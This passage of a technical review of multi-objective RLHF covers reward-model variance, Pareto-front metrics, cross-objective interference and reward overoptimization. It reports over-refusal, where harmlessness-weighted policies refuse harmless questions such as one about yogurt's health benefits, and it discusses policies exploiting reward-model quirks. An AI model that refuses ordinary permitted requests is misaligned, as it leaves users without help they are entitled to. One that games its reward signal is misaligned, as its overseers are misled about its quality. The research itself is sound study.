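Reward variance also depends on the policy. If the policy writes A only 1% of the time, even a gap of 1 yields a gradient of 0.0099. The same reward model can therefore train one policy quickly and another slowly, and a single benchmark score can't reflect that difference. This may be one reason reward models with a different origin did so badly in the PPO runs on Tulu, though a mismatch could also do harm by making the scores less accurate on the policy's own text.

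To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with ArmoRM standing in for human judgement. Five reward models learned from ArmoRM's preferences and agreed with them on 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own responses. A sixth kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but shrank the differences between scores, so it had perfect accuracy and the lowest variance. Training on this sixth model raised the true reward, ArmoRM's score, much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first passes through the training prompts, a reward model that made errors raised it more than ArmoRM itself did.

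After one pass of training, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The researchers tested only six reward models and built one of them to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so the negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy generally hurts training. Accuracy mattered more as training went on, because true reward levelled off sooner, and sometimes fell, under the less accurate reward models.

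A second experiment used four public reward models and several small policies. The best reward model varied from policy to policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy, and policies trained with it gained the most as measured by its own scores. Because it was inaccurate, they did not make the largest true gains. High variance speeds up training towards the outputs a reward model scores highly, even when those scores are wrong.

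### From one overall reward to several

The results for a single reward apply most directly to methods that train a separate policy for each objective, such as parameter merging in *Rewarded soups*, because each run uses one reward model and one policy, as in the experiments. They don't cover what happens when those policies are combined. For methods that train on a weighted sum of rewards, the results carry over only if further conditions hold during training.

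A reward model has to get the gaps between scores right as well as the order, even for a method that only picks the best response. In the invented example below, the helpfulness reward model ranks two replies correctly but makes the gap between their scores too small.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A, true scores | 2.0 | 0.0 | **1.00** |
| Reply B, true scores | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
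| Reply A, reward models' scores | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.60 |
| Reply B, reward models' scores | 1.0 | 0.5 | **0.75** |

Both reward models are 100% accurate on this pair, yet their weighted sum scores the wrong reply higher. Razin and colleagues prove that, with a single reward, a perfectly accurate model is always the best one for picking among finished answers. That result does not extend to a weighted sum of two perfectly accurate models.

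The weighted sum also needs enough variance at every weighting that users may choose. Razin and colleagues suggest that combining several reward models can reduce the risk of a weak signal, since one may separate responses that another scores alike. But objectives that conflict can cancel each other out. For two rewards with weights *w* and 1 − *w*,

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_{\mathbf{w}}) = w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1) + (1-w)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r_2) + 2w(1-w)\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2).$$

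If two rewards each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.8 over the policy's responses, their weighted sum has a variance of 1 when all the weight is on one objective but only 0.1 at equal weights. Training would then be slowest near equal weights, where the user wants a compromise. A run of fixed length could make the compromise look worse than it needs to be, even with accurate reward models.

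The evidence is discouraging on whether a better reward model for one objective also improves the policy on that objective. Wen and colleagues split their prompts into categories and compared reward-model accuracy in each category with the outcome in each. When the reward model only picked responses, accuracy on maths prompts was the best predictor of the outcome on maths prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.61. Under PPO the correlation fell to 0.15, and accuracy on safety prompts predicted the maths outcome better, at 0.31. They suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO training. Prompt categories are not objectives, but objectives may influence each other in the same way, because a policy trained on their weighted sum also shares its parameters between everything it learns.

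Finally, every reward model has to suit the policy it trains. When a developer takes a helpfulness model from one source and a harmlessness model from another, either could have the kind of mismatch with the policy that spoiled PPO runs for Malik and colleagues. If the harmlessness model gives a weak or misleading signal on the policy's own text, the policy may learn mainly from the helpfulness model, whatever the preference weights are.

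A direct test would vary the reward models and the weights together, and measure each objective separately in the trained policies. With nine candidate reward models for helpfulness, nine for harmlessness and five weightings, a full design needs 405 policies, compared with the nine in the voting experiment. A smaller version could keep the harmlessness model and the weights fixed and change only the helpfulness model. Its nine policies would give a first indication of whether a helpfulness model with a higher benchmark score produces a more helpful policy, and how much less harmless that policy is.

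## How a set of trade-offs is scored

A multi-objective method produces one result for each choice of preference weights, so comparing two methods means comparing two sets of results. Researchers plot each set as points, with one axis per objective, and usually reduce it to a few summary scores. How they calculate those scores affects which method wins and whether the winner would also give users better choices.

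One result Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that averages 3 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness dominates one that averages 2 and 3, but not one that averages 1 and 4, which is better on harmlessness. The Pareto front is the set of achievable results that no other achievable result dominates. Nobody knows the true front for a language model, so in practice researchers use "front" to mean the points a method produced in their tests, some of which may dominate others.

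### From weights to points

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues published tests of their method, MAESTRO, which trains one model to follow weights stated in the prompt. During training, MAESTRO concentrates on the weightings at which the model currently earns the least reward. For each pair of objectives, the team tested eleven weightings, from 0.0/1.0 to 1.0/0.0 in steps of 0.1. At each weighting, the model answered the test prompts, one reward model per objective scored the answers, and the two average scores gave one point on the plot. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) had used the same eleven weightings.

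The MAESTRO tests used models that are small by 2026 standards. Every method started from Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, and responses were capped at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. GPT-2-large reward models trained on the two halves of HH-RLHF scored helpfulness and harmlessness. Lee and colleagues scored humour with a humour classifier, and they describe this objective as favouring brief, casual replies over long explanations. Trade-offs in such short replies may not carry over to longer ones, which have room for both a full answer and a warning. In the main comparison, the same reward models were used to train the policies and score them, though the team re-scored some responses with other reward models as a check.

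Each point is an average, so policies that behave differently can share the same point. In the invented hunting example from the first section, the plain list of animals scored 2.0 for helpfulness and −0.5 for harmlessness, and the refusal scored −1.0 and 1.5. A policy that gives each of these replies half the time averages 0.5 on both objectives, although its users never see a balanced reply. A policy whose every reply scores 0.5 on both is plotted at the same point.

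### Six measures and a worked example

Suppose researchers test *K* weightings of *N* objectives. Write **J**<sub>k</sub> for the list of average scores at the *k*-th weighting **w**<sub>k</sub>, and *s*<sub>k</sub> for the weighted sum of those scores. Hypervolume is the size of the region between the results and a reference point **z**:

$$\text{hypervolume} = \mathrm{Vol}\Big(\bigcup_{k=1}^{K} [\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{J}_k]\Big),$$

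where [**z**, **J**<sub>k</sub>] is the box with **z** at one corner and **J**<sub>k</sub> at the opposite one. Areas where boxes overlap count once.

Three other measures use the weighted sums. The inner product is their average, the worst-served return is the lowest of them, and the preference gap is the distance from lowest to highest:

$$\text{inner product} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k, \qquad \text{worst-served return} = \min_k s_k, \qquad \text{gap} = \max_k s_k - \min_k s_k.$$

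Sparsity and spacing describe how the points lie along the front. With the points in order, and with *d*<sub>k</sub> as the distance from point *k* to its nearest neighbour,

$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{1}{N(K-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \lVert \mathbf{J}_k - \mathbf{J}_{k+1} \rVert^2, \qquad \text{spacing} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(d_k - \bar d\,\big)^2}.$$

In an invented example, front A has the points (1, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 1), and front B has (0.5, 5), (2, 2) and (5, 0.5). On each front, the first point comes from putting all the weight on the second objective, the middle point from equal weights, and the last from putting all the weight on the first objective.

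| Measure | Better if | Front A | Front B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | higher | **11** | 7 |
| Hypervolume from (−5, −5) | higher | 76 | **82** |
| Inner product | higher | 3.67 | **4.00** |
| Worst-served return | higher | **3** | 2 |
| Preference gap | lower | **1** | 3 |
| Sparsity | lower | **2.5** | 5.6 |
| Spacing | lower | 0 | 0 |

Front A's area of 11 is the sum of three vertical slices. Its region is 4 high from 0 to 1, 3 high from 1 to 3, and 1 high from 3 to 4, which gives 4 + 6 + 1. Front B has better extremes and a worse middle. Moving the reference point down and to the left adds strips whose length depends on the extremes, so B gains area faster than A. The two fronts tie when the reference point is at (−2, −2), and B leads when it is further out on the diagonal.

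The choice of reference point therefore decides the winner here. Some common rules for choosing it depend on which methods are compared, so adding a weak baseline can reverse the ranking of two strong methods. Lee and colleagues take the worst score that any method obtained on each objective and subtract a tenth of the range. For A and B alone, this rule gives (0.05, 0.05), and A wins by 10.6 to 6.5. Adding a third method with a single poor result at (−4, −4) moves the reference point to (−4.9, −4.9), and B then wins by 80.0 to 74.2, although neither A's front nor B's has changed.

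The results also depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying one reward by five multiplies every hypervolume by five if the reference point is rescaled to match, so the ranking stays the same. But it changes the relative distances between points along the front. In the example, multiplying the second objective's scores by five changes the spacing from a tie at 0 to 2.2 for A and 3.3 for B. Zhong and colleagues multiplied their reward models' outputs by five to match the scale of a public model, which makes every hypervolume 25 times larger when there are two objectives. Raw hypervolumes from different papers are therefore not comparable.

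The zero point also affects how the fronts compare, although it is only a convention. Adding 10 to all of the first reward model's scores makes the worst-served return 4 for A and 5 for B, so B now leads, and it makes the preference gaps equal. The inner product rises by the same amount for both fronts.

### When the measures disagree

The same kind of disagreement occurs in real results. Lee and colleagues compared five methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using one scorer for the quality of the summary and another for whether it added anything the post didn't support. One of the methods, Bone Soups, is a variant of parameter merging in which each model trains on a skewed mixture of rewards. Another, Panacea, writes the preference weights into the model's parameters. Lee and colleagues built their own version of Panacea to get its figures, because they found no code they could run in their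 set-up. All figures are averages over five random seeds.

| Method | Hypervolume | Inner product | Worst-served return | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.923 | 0.329 | −0.274 | 1.958 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | **−0.184** | 2.256 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.321 | 0.331 | −0.244 | **1.324** |
| Panacea | 0.790 | **0.670** | −0.618 | 3.139 |
| MAESTRO | **1.478** | 0.604 | −0.282 | 2.153 |

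A different method scores best on each measure. Panacea has the best inner product and the lowest hypervolume. Its return at its best-served weighting is 2.52 (its worst-served return plus its preference gap), the highest of the five, but its worst-served return is the lowest. High returns at some weightings apparently lift Panacea's average, while its points enclose little area. MAESTRO leads Bone Soups on hypervolume by 0.008, far less than the standard deviation of 0.111 between its runs, and a different reference point might reverse their order.

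On BeaverTails prompts, by contrast, MAESTRO came first on all four measures for both pairs of objectives. For harmlessness and helpfulness, its hypervolume was 10.59 against 9.48 for Bone Soups, a gap about five times the larger of the two standard deviations. If one method's result dominates its rival's at every weighting, none of hypervolume, inner product and worst-served return can rank the rival higher, but when the fronts cross, the choice among these three measures can change which method ranks higher.

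Sparsity and spacing can favour the poorer front. In one test by Zhong and colleagues, with Llama 2 and two objectives, Panacea had a hypervolume of 840 against 519 for rewarded soups. Rewarded soups still scored better on sparsity (890 against 5,333) and spacing (90 against 276). Points on a short front are close together, and a model that ignored the weights would score a perfect 0 on both measures. The preference gap has a similar weakness, and Lee and colleagues warn that it should be interpreted alongside the worst-served return and the plot.

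Hypervolume is also hard to interpret when there are many objectives. On a test with ten objectives, Zhong and colleagues report a hypervolume of 0.12 for Panacea and 0.01 for rewarded soups, and they describe Panacea's result as an order of magnitude better. But a ten-dimensional box becomes twelve times larger if each side grows by only 28%.

### What a weighted sum cannot reach

Front B also shows a limit of linear scalarization. At equal weights, the weighted sum is 2.75 at each end and 2 at the middle point, (2, 2). At any other weighting, one of the ends scores above 2.75. A policy trained to maximize the weighted sum would therefore never end up at (2, 2), even though neither end dominates it. In front A, the middle point has the highest weighted sum whenever the weight on the first objective is between one third and two thirds.

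A weighted sum generally finds the points where a front bulges outwards. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *ParetoHqD* that where the front curves inwards, only its endpoints can get the highest total. They also point out that very different results can have the same total. With weights of 0.5 each, for example, (1, 4) and (4, 1) both total 2.5. Their method represents a preference as a direction in the space of scores, starting from the point with the best score on each objective, and trains on responses near the resulting line.

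Zhong and colleagues argue that weighted sums can reach the entire front because policies can be mixed. Choosing between the two ends of front B with equal probability gives an average of (2.75, 2.75), which dominates (2, 2). If a language model can represent every such mixture, the set of achievable averages has no inward curves, and every point on the front maximizes the weighted sum for some weighting. Zhong and colleagues consider this assumption easy to satisfy, while Lee and colleagues call it an idealization for any single model. The argument also applies only to averages, so a user who wants a moderate reply every time gains nothing from a model that alternates between two extremes.

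Tchebycheff scalarization can replace the weighted sum. It minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result. With (5, 5) as the ideal and equal weights, this shortfall is 2.25 at either end of front B and 1.5 at (2, 2), so the middle point scores best. Zhong and colleagues trained Panacea with each method using direct preference optimization, and the Tchebycheff version had slightly lower hypervolume in both tests. They found Tchebycheff scalarization less suitable for RLHF because developers seldom know the highest possible reward.

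A method that reaches an inward part of the front may not score any higher for it, because the inner product, the worst-served return and the preference gap all use weighted sums. On front B at equal weights, (2, 2) contributes 2 to the inner product, and either end contributes 2.75. A model that gave an extreme result to everyone who asked for balance would therefore have a higher inner product than one that gave them (2, 2).

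Evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced results either, as Lee and colleagues note, citing earlier work on optimization. If the three points of front A were the only achievable results, the usual eleven weightings would produce (1, 4) four times, (3, 3) three times and (4, 1) four times.

### Whether there is a trade-off to trace

A front is only interesting if its objectives conflict. To measure conflict without using a multi-objective method, Lee and colleagues took responses from a model that had learned from example answers but had not trained on either reward. They scored the responses with two reward models and counted how often both put a pair in the same order. Unrelated reward models would agree on 50% of pairs.

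| Data | Objectives | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.0% |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.1% |
| BeaverTails | Humour, helpfulness | 35.6% |
| HH-RLHF | Humour, helpfulness | 38.3% |
| Reddit posts | Summary quality, faithfulness | 43.6% |

On dialogue, responses that score higher on helpfulness usually score lower on harmlessness. On summarization, the two scores are nearly independent, so a policy can often improve both at once. Many of the results at different weightings then dominate others, leaving few on the front. This may explain why the four measures gave four different winners on summarization.

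Lee and colleagues also tried another reward model for summary quality. It agreed with the faithfulness scorer on 43.8% of pairs, almost the same rate as before. This time MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every weighting, and its front collapsed to a single point. Even separate policies for each weighting spread out only slightly. The earlier test had produced a usable front at a similar rate of agreement, so the rate alone doesn't predict how wide a front will be.

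Low agreement between scorers may also reflect how they were trained more than any real conflict between the qualities they are meant to measure. The harmlessness scorer was trained on HH-RLHF's red-team conversations, so it learned little about harmless questions. Part of the 74% disagreement could therefore come from how the data was collected, and a method could get a larger hypervolume by tracing a trade-off that would disappear with better labels.

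### When one objective falls as the total rises

Joint training can also make one objective worse partway through, even as the weighted sum improves. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) tests nine existing ways of combining objectives and a new one, mostly on small language models. It counts interference when one objective falls from its peak by more than both the measurement noise and 15% of its range, while another improves.

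On a set of mathematics problems, with accuracy, clarity and conciseness as objectives, 19 of 30 training runs showed interference by this definition, and accuracy was the objective that fell each time. Interference depended heavily on the starting model. Eighteen of the 19 runs used the two Qwen2.5 models, while on Qwen3-1.7B only the plain weighted sum caused interference.

Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one objective, so Lu and Jiang also trained a policy on accuracy alone. Its accuracy ended at 0.535, compared with 0.359 for the policy trained on all three objectives with equal weight. Accuracy fell by 0.059 from its peak in the first policy and by 0.141 in the second, so most of the second policy's drop came from training on the objectives together. Both policies still ended well above their starting accuracy, so interference in this sense often means losing part of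 a gain.

The results on summarizing news articles were worse. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the article fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Their faithfulness rose, since such short summaries contain little that could be wrong.

To explain such losses, Lu and Jiang derive a rule for a small training step of size η. The change in objective *m* is approximately

$$\Delta J_m \approx \eta \,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_{\mathbf{w}}) = \eta \sum_{j} w_j \,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j),$$

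where the covariance is over the policy's own responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. An objective improves if the responses with a high weighted sum also tend to score well on that objective.

Suppose helpfulness scores have a variance of 1, harmlessness scores have a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is −0.4. At equal weights, the covariance with the weighted sum is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.075 for harmlessness. Harmlessness therefore gets worse even with half the weight, and it would need more than 61.5% of the weight to improve. The weighted sum still rises, because its covariance with itself is its variance, which is 0.1125 here and can never be negative. A developer who tracks only the weighted sum would therefore see steady progress and miss the decline in harmlessness.

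The rule covers one step at a time and doesn't explain every loss. In an instruction-following test, it correctly flagged helpfulness, which ended 0.04 below its starting value while obedience to stated constraints rose by 0.19. Accuracy on the mathematics problems also fell from its peak, but the covariance was almost never negative for it or for coverage in the news summaries.

Lu and Jiang use the same covariance in a remedy that raises an objective's weight when its covariance drops below a target. With the highest target they tried, final accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 0.358 to 0.435, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859, and accuracy ended up with 74% of the total weight. The remedy protects an objective by changing the balance the developer chose, and it didn't prevent the collapse in coverage.

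A plot of separate scores can show these losses if it includes the model's scores before and during training. In one experiment, Zhong and colleagues found that Panacea scored higher than its starting model on both helpfulness and harmlessness at every weighting they checked. Comparing finished methods only with each other would not show whether all of them had made one objective worse.

### The case for these measures

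Automatic scoring lets researchers test far more responses than people could judge. The BeaverTails test set has about 3,000 prompts. Running all of them at eleven weightings produces 33,000 responses per method, which need 66,000 scores if there are two objectives. At a minute per score, a person would need 1,100 hours to judge one run of one method. Reward models can also reproduce their scores on the same responses, and researchers can repeat the training with new random seeds to see how much of a method's lead is noise.

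Fronts also show what happens between the extremes, which matters when nobody knows what balance users want. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) argue that in that case developers should offer several policies that cover the front. Their method trains the policies together to maximize hypervolume. A near copy of an existing policy adds almost no hypervolume, so the policies have to differ. Because adding a point never reduces hypervolume, comparisons need equal numbers of test points. Without its middle point, front A's hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), falls from 11 to 7.

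Mukherjee and colleagues rescale every objective to run from 0 to 1 and measure from zero, so their reference point doesn't depend on rival methods. But someone still has to choose the constant in the rescaling that determines which level of performance counts as zero.

They also restate hypervolume, using an earlier result, in a way that makes its assumptions about users easier to see. Up to a constant factor,

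$$\text{hypervolume} \propto \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{u}}\left[\max_k \, \min_j \left(\frac{J_{k,j} - z_j}{u_j}\right)^{N}\right],$$

where **u** is a random direction in which no objective gets worse, with every such direction equally likely. Each direction stands for a ratio in which a user might want the objectives to improve on the reference point. The expression takes the best available policy for that ratio, measures how far it gets, raises the distance to the power *N* and averages over all directions. Hypervolume thus ranks methods as a population of users would if their desired ratios were spread evenly and each user always received the most suitable policy. If most users want nearly the same balance, a method can win on hypervolume through results that hardly anyone would choose.

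## Whether reported gains hold under other reward models and in other hands

Multi-objective papers commonly grade a policy with the same reward models that trained it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say so in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO). GAPO rescales each objective's gradient at every training step to give more weight to objectives with more room to improve. One version divides each gradient by its length, and the other by the square of its length. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for helpfulness and harmlessness with the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF*, then scored the resulting policies with the same two models. The table shows the results on about 8,200 test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF.

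| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Responses scored harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.88% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.48% |
| *Safe RLHF* | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.35% |
| GAPO, divided by length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.82% |
| GAPO, divided by squared length | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.19% |

Such scores show how well a training method works as an optimizer. On new prompts, GAPO's policies scored higher on both rewards than the *Safe RLHF* policy, although all were trained with the same reward models. Using two scores also helps expose some failures. The policy trained only on harmlessness refuses most prompts, so it gets the best harmlessness score and the worst helpfulness score.

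Testing a policy with the same reward models used to train it hides those models' errors. If the helpfulness model overrates long answers, the policy learns to write them during training and is overrated for them again in the test. A better optimizer gains more from such errors, so they may account for part of its lead.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare each policy with the starting model, using 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 hostile ones for harmlessness. Dividing by length did much better than dividing by squared length, though the two versions had scored similarly under the reward models. Both the judge and the prompts had changed, so either could explain the difference. The test is also small, and with 83 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

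### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is trained harder and harder against one imperfect reward model. To avoid the cost of human labels, their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaces human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treats this "gold" model's scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized policies against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

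The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' d).$$

The first applies to reinforcement learning with PPO. The second applies to best-of-*n* sampling, where the policy writes *n* responses and the proxy picks one. The α terms describe the early improvement and the β terms the losses that build up later. (This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) Setting the slope of the first curve to zero puts its peak at *d* = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>. The whole gain has gone by e<sup>α/β</sup>, about 2.7 times as far from the start. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve gives:

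| KL divergence | *d* | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | **1.36** |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 8 | −0.32 |

The proxy score eventually grows roughly in proportion to *d*. A developer who saw only that score would therefore prefer the policy at 36 to the one at 4, although the policy at 36 has less than half the true gain. The proxy score could also misrank two multi-objective methods that stop at different distances.

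Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve from data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and the curve then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. They also found that larger proxies lost less to overoptimization, but proxies of every size learned little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

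Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy producing text unlike the text the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Random noise alone cannot explain the fall, as Wen and colleagues' analysis also implies.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance from the initial policy. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. By contrast, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) reports that in PPO experiments, optimizing a cautious combination of several reward models' scores always reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing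 performance.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later research found the same rise and fall in direct methods, which train without a separate reward model. It also notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curves change with the amount of preference data. A developer therefore can't use their results to calculate how many more labels would make a longer training run safe.

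The gold model also limits what the experiment can show about people. Its labels are correct by definition, so the experiment tests whether a reward model stays accurate on the policy's own text, but not whether the labels measure the right thing. Gao and colleagues call this the study's main limitation. With human labels, a policy can also overoptimize for the raters' mistakes.

### When several rewards stop being good guides

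In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) extended the study of overoptimization to combined rewards. To their knowledge, this was the first such study. GPT-2 wrote the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the real next line. The other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They used an average of other automatic measures of lexical quality and diversity as the ground truth.

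Moskovitz and colleagues first trained policies on each of two rewards separately, without a KL penalty. Both times, the ground-truth score rose and then fell. They call the reward value where the score peaked the "proxy point", because beyond it the reward is no longer a useful proxy. They then fitted a surface that predicted the ground-truth score from both rewards together. The surface peaked at a different pair of reward values from the two proxy points found separately, which they attribute to correlation between the rewards.

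An invented formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that two reward scores *a* and *b* relate to true quality by

$$Q = 4a + 4b - a^2 - b^2 - ab,$$

where the last term represents something both rewards encourage, such as length, which becomes excessive sooner when both push for it. If *b* stays at 0, quality peaks at 4 when *a* reaches 2, and the same holds for *b* when *a* stays at 0. Raising both to 2 also gives a quality of 4, so the second reward has added nothing. The best result is 5.33, with both scores at 1.33. A developer who tested each reward separately would have set both targets too high.

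The evidence for the shift is weaker than the evidence for the single-reward curves. The surface is based on runs that each trained on only one reward, and none of those runs reached its predicted highest point. The study used one small model and one dataset, and it relied on text measures instead of human ratings.

Moskovitz and colleagues' remedy trains the policy to reach each proxy point without passing it, and adjusts the reward weights during training. They report better ground-truth scores, but finding the points requires access to the ground truth during training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the approach with a learned reward model instead of the text measures, but used only one reward, so it could not test how rewards interact.

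Overoptimization may affect the ends of a front most. At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, nearly all the training pressure falls on one reward, so that reward is more likely to pass its proxy point than at equal weights. If so, the ends are the least reliable part of the front, and they can also add a lot of hypervolume. Stopping every run at the same step wouldn't solve the problem, because the rewards may reach their proxy points at different times.

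### Updating the reward models

Another defence is to collect new labels on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues use their curve to estimate the benefit. In the invented example, one run to a distance of 4 gains 1.23. Four rounds of distance 1, each with a new reward model, gain 1.00 each, or 4.00 in total. In general, splitting a distance *d* into *k* rounds adds β*d* log *k*. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, which the team didn't test.

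With several objectives, the choice of labels for an update matters. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) study tasks with two requirements in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*. In one experiment, a policy solves school maths problems and succeeds only if the answer is correct and appears in a box. A separate scorer checks for the box. Suppose a developer tests this scorer by how often it ranks a successful response above an unsuccessful one. Then

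$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}},$$

where *q* is the share of failures that do have a box. *A*<sub>own</sub> is the scorer's accuracy when the failed response lacks a box, and *A*<sub>cross</sub> is its accuracy when the failed response has one.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a box | 42% | 98% |
| Successful responses | 30% | 65% |
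| Failures that have a box (*q*) | 16% | 96% |
| Measured accuracy of the box scorer | 0.919 | 0.506 |
| Accuracy against responses without a box | 0.997 | 0.995 |

The scorer still detects a missing box almost perfectly, but it appears to have dropped to the level of guessing because, after training, nearly every failure was a boxed wrong answer, which a box scorer cannot detect. Even an exact check for the box would have dropped from 0.922 to 0.519.

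A developer who responded to the drop by retraining the scorer on overall success could damage the scorer. In Cieślak and Łubiński's experiments on heart-recording (ECG) data, such updates made the scorer worse at its own task and led to more violations of the requirement. Correct labels for the single requirement may not help either if the new data contains too few failures. In a test on text labelled for emotion, a scorer for the absence of annoyance reached only 0.545 (chance is 0.5) when its training data included eight failures. Keeping enough failures in the data prevented the damage in the ECG experiments.

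Cieślak and Łubiński don't claim that any developer runs this exact cycle of testing and retraining. By analogy, a policy trained for harmlessness may write so few harmful replies that new overall preferences on its responses reveal little about harm. A developer would then need to deliberately add harmful examples to test or update the harmlessness model.

### Scoring finished responses again

A less demanding check is to rescore the policies' existing responses with reward models that weren't used in training. Lee and colleagues did this for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. Their method, MAESTRO, still had the outermost front on both datasets. The performance of Rewards-in-Context dropped sharply, leaving its front well inside those of the methods that use reinforcement learning.

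Lee and colleagues suggest that Rewards-in-Context depends more on its reward models because it learns to reproduce their scores from examples. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. Rewards-in-Context already had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods on BeaverTails under the original scorers, 6.60 against 7.72 for the next lowest, before the new scorers made things worse.

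MAESTRO's result is evidence that its lead doesn't come only from quirks of the reward models used to train it. But the held-out scorers are also models, and they may share errors with the originals. Suppose a policy gains 3 points under its training scorer, with 1 from better answers, 1 from a confident tone that both scorers overrate, and 1 from a quirk of the training scorer. The held-out scorer wouldn't reward the quirk, so the measured gain would fall to 2 points, twice the real improvement. Gao and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own experiment, because reward models may be substantially correlated with one another.

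### The yogurt question

On HH-RLHF, the same check exposed a fault in every method. When the weights favoured harmlessness, the policies refused harmless questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness reward model used in training scored these refusals positively, while the held-out model scored them negatively.

The change of sign is weak evidence by itself, because a reward model's zero point is usually arbitrary. Stronger evidence is that in the harmlessness-heavy half of every HH-RLHF front, the held-out scores for helpfulness and harmlessness both got worse as the preference moved toward harmlessness. By those scores, a user who asked for more harmlessness would get a less harmless model as well as a less helpful one, instead of trading some helpfulness for harmlessness.

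The policies learned to refuse harmless questions too, probably because of a weakness in HH-RLHF's red-team data that Bai and colleagues had reported in 2022, four years before Lee and colleagues' experiments. The reward model's training data contained few examples in which refusing was a mistake.

Comparing methods by their training rewards could not have revealed the problem, because every policy had it and was rewarded for it. A second reward model exposed it, but a person had to read the responses to see which reward model was wrong.

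Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the cleaner of the two held-out comparisons because its prompts really are harmful, so a refusal is the right response. That is reasonable for ranking the methods, but the HH-RLHF result matters more for predicting what users would experience, because people ask a chat assistant far more questions like the one about yogurt than questions about committing crimes.

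### Results from another team

A method can also lose its advantage when somebody else trains it. Zhong and colleagues, who developed Panacea, compared it with rewarded soups. Lee and colleagues, who invented neither method, repeated the comparison. The table gives the hypervolumes, which are comparable only within a row.

| Who ran the test | Task | Rewarded soups | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Two objectives, Llama 2 | 519 | **840** |
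| Lee and colleagues | Harmlessness and helpfulness, BeaverTails | **8.79** | 7.72 |
| Lee and colleagues | Humour and helpfulness, BeaverTails | **5.54** | 4.46 |
| Lee and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | **0.92** | 0.79 |

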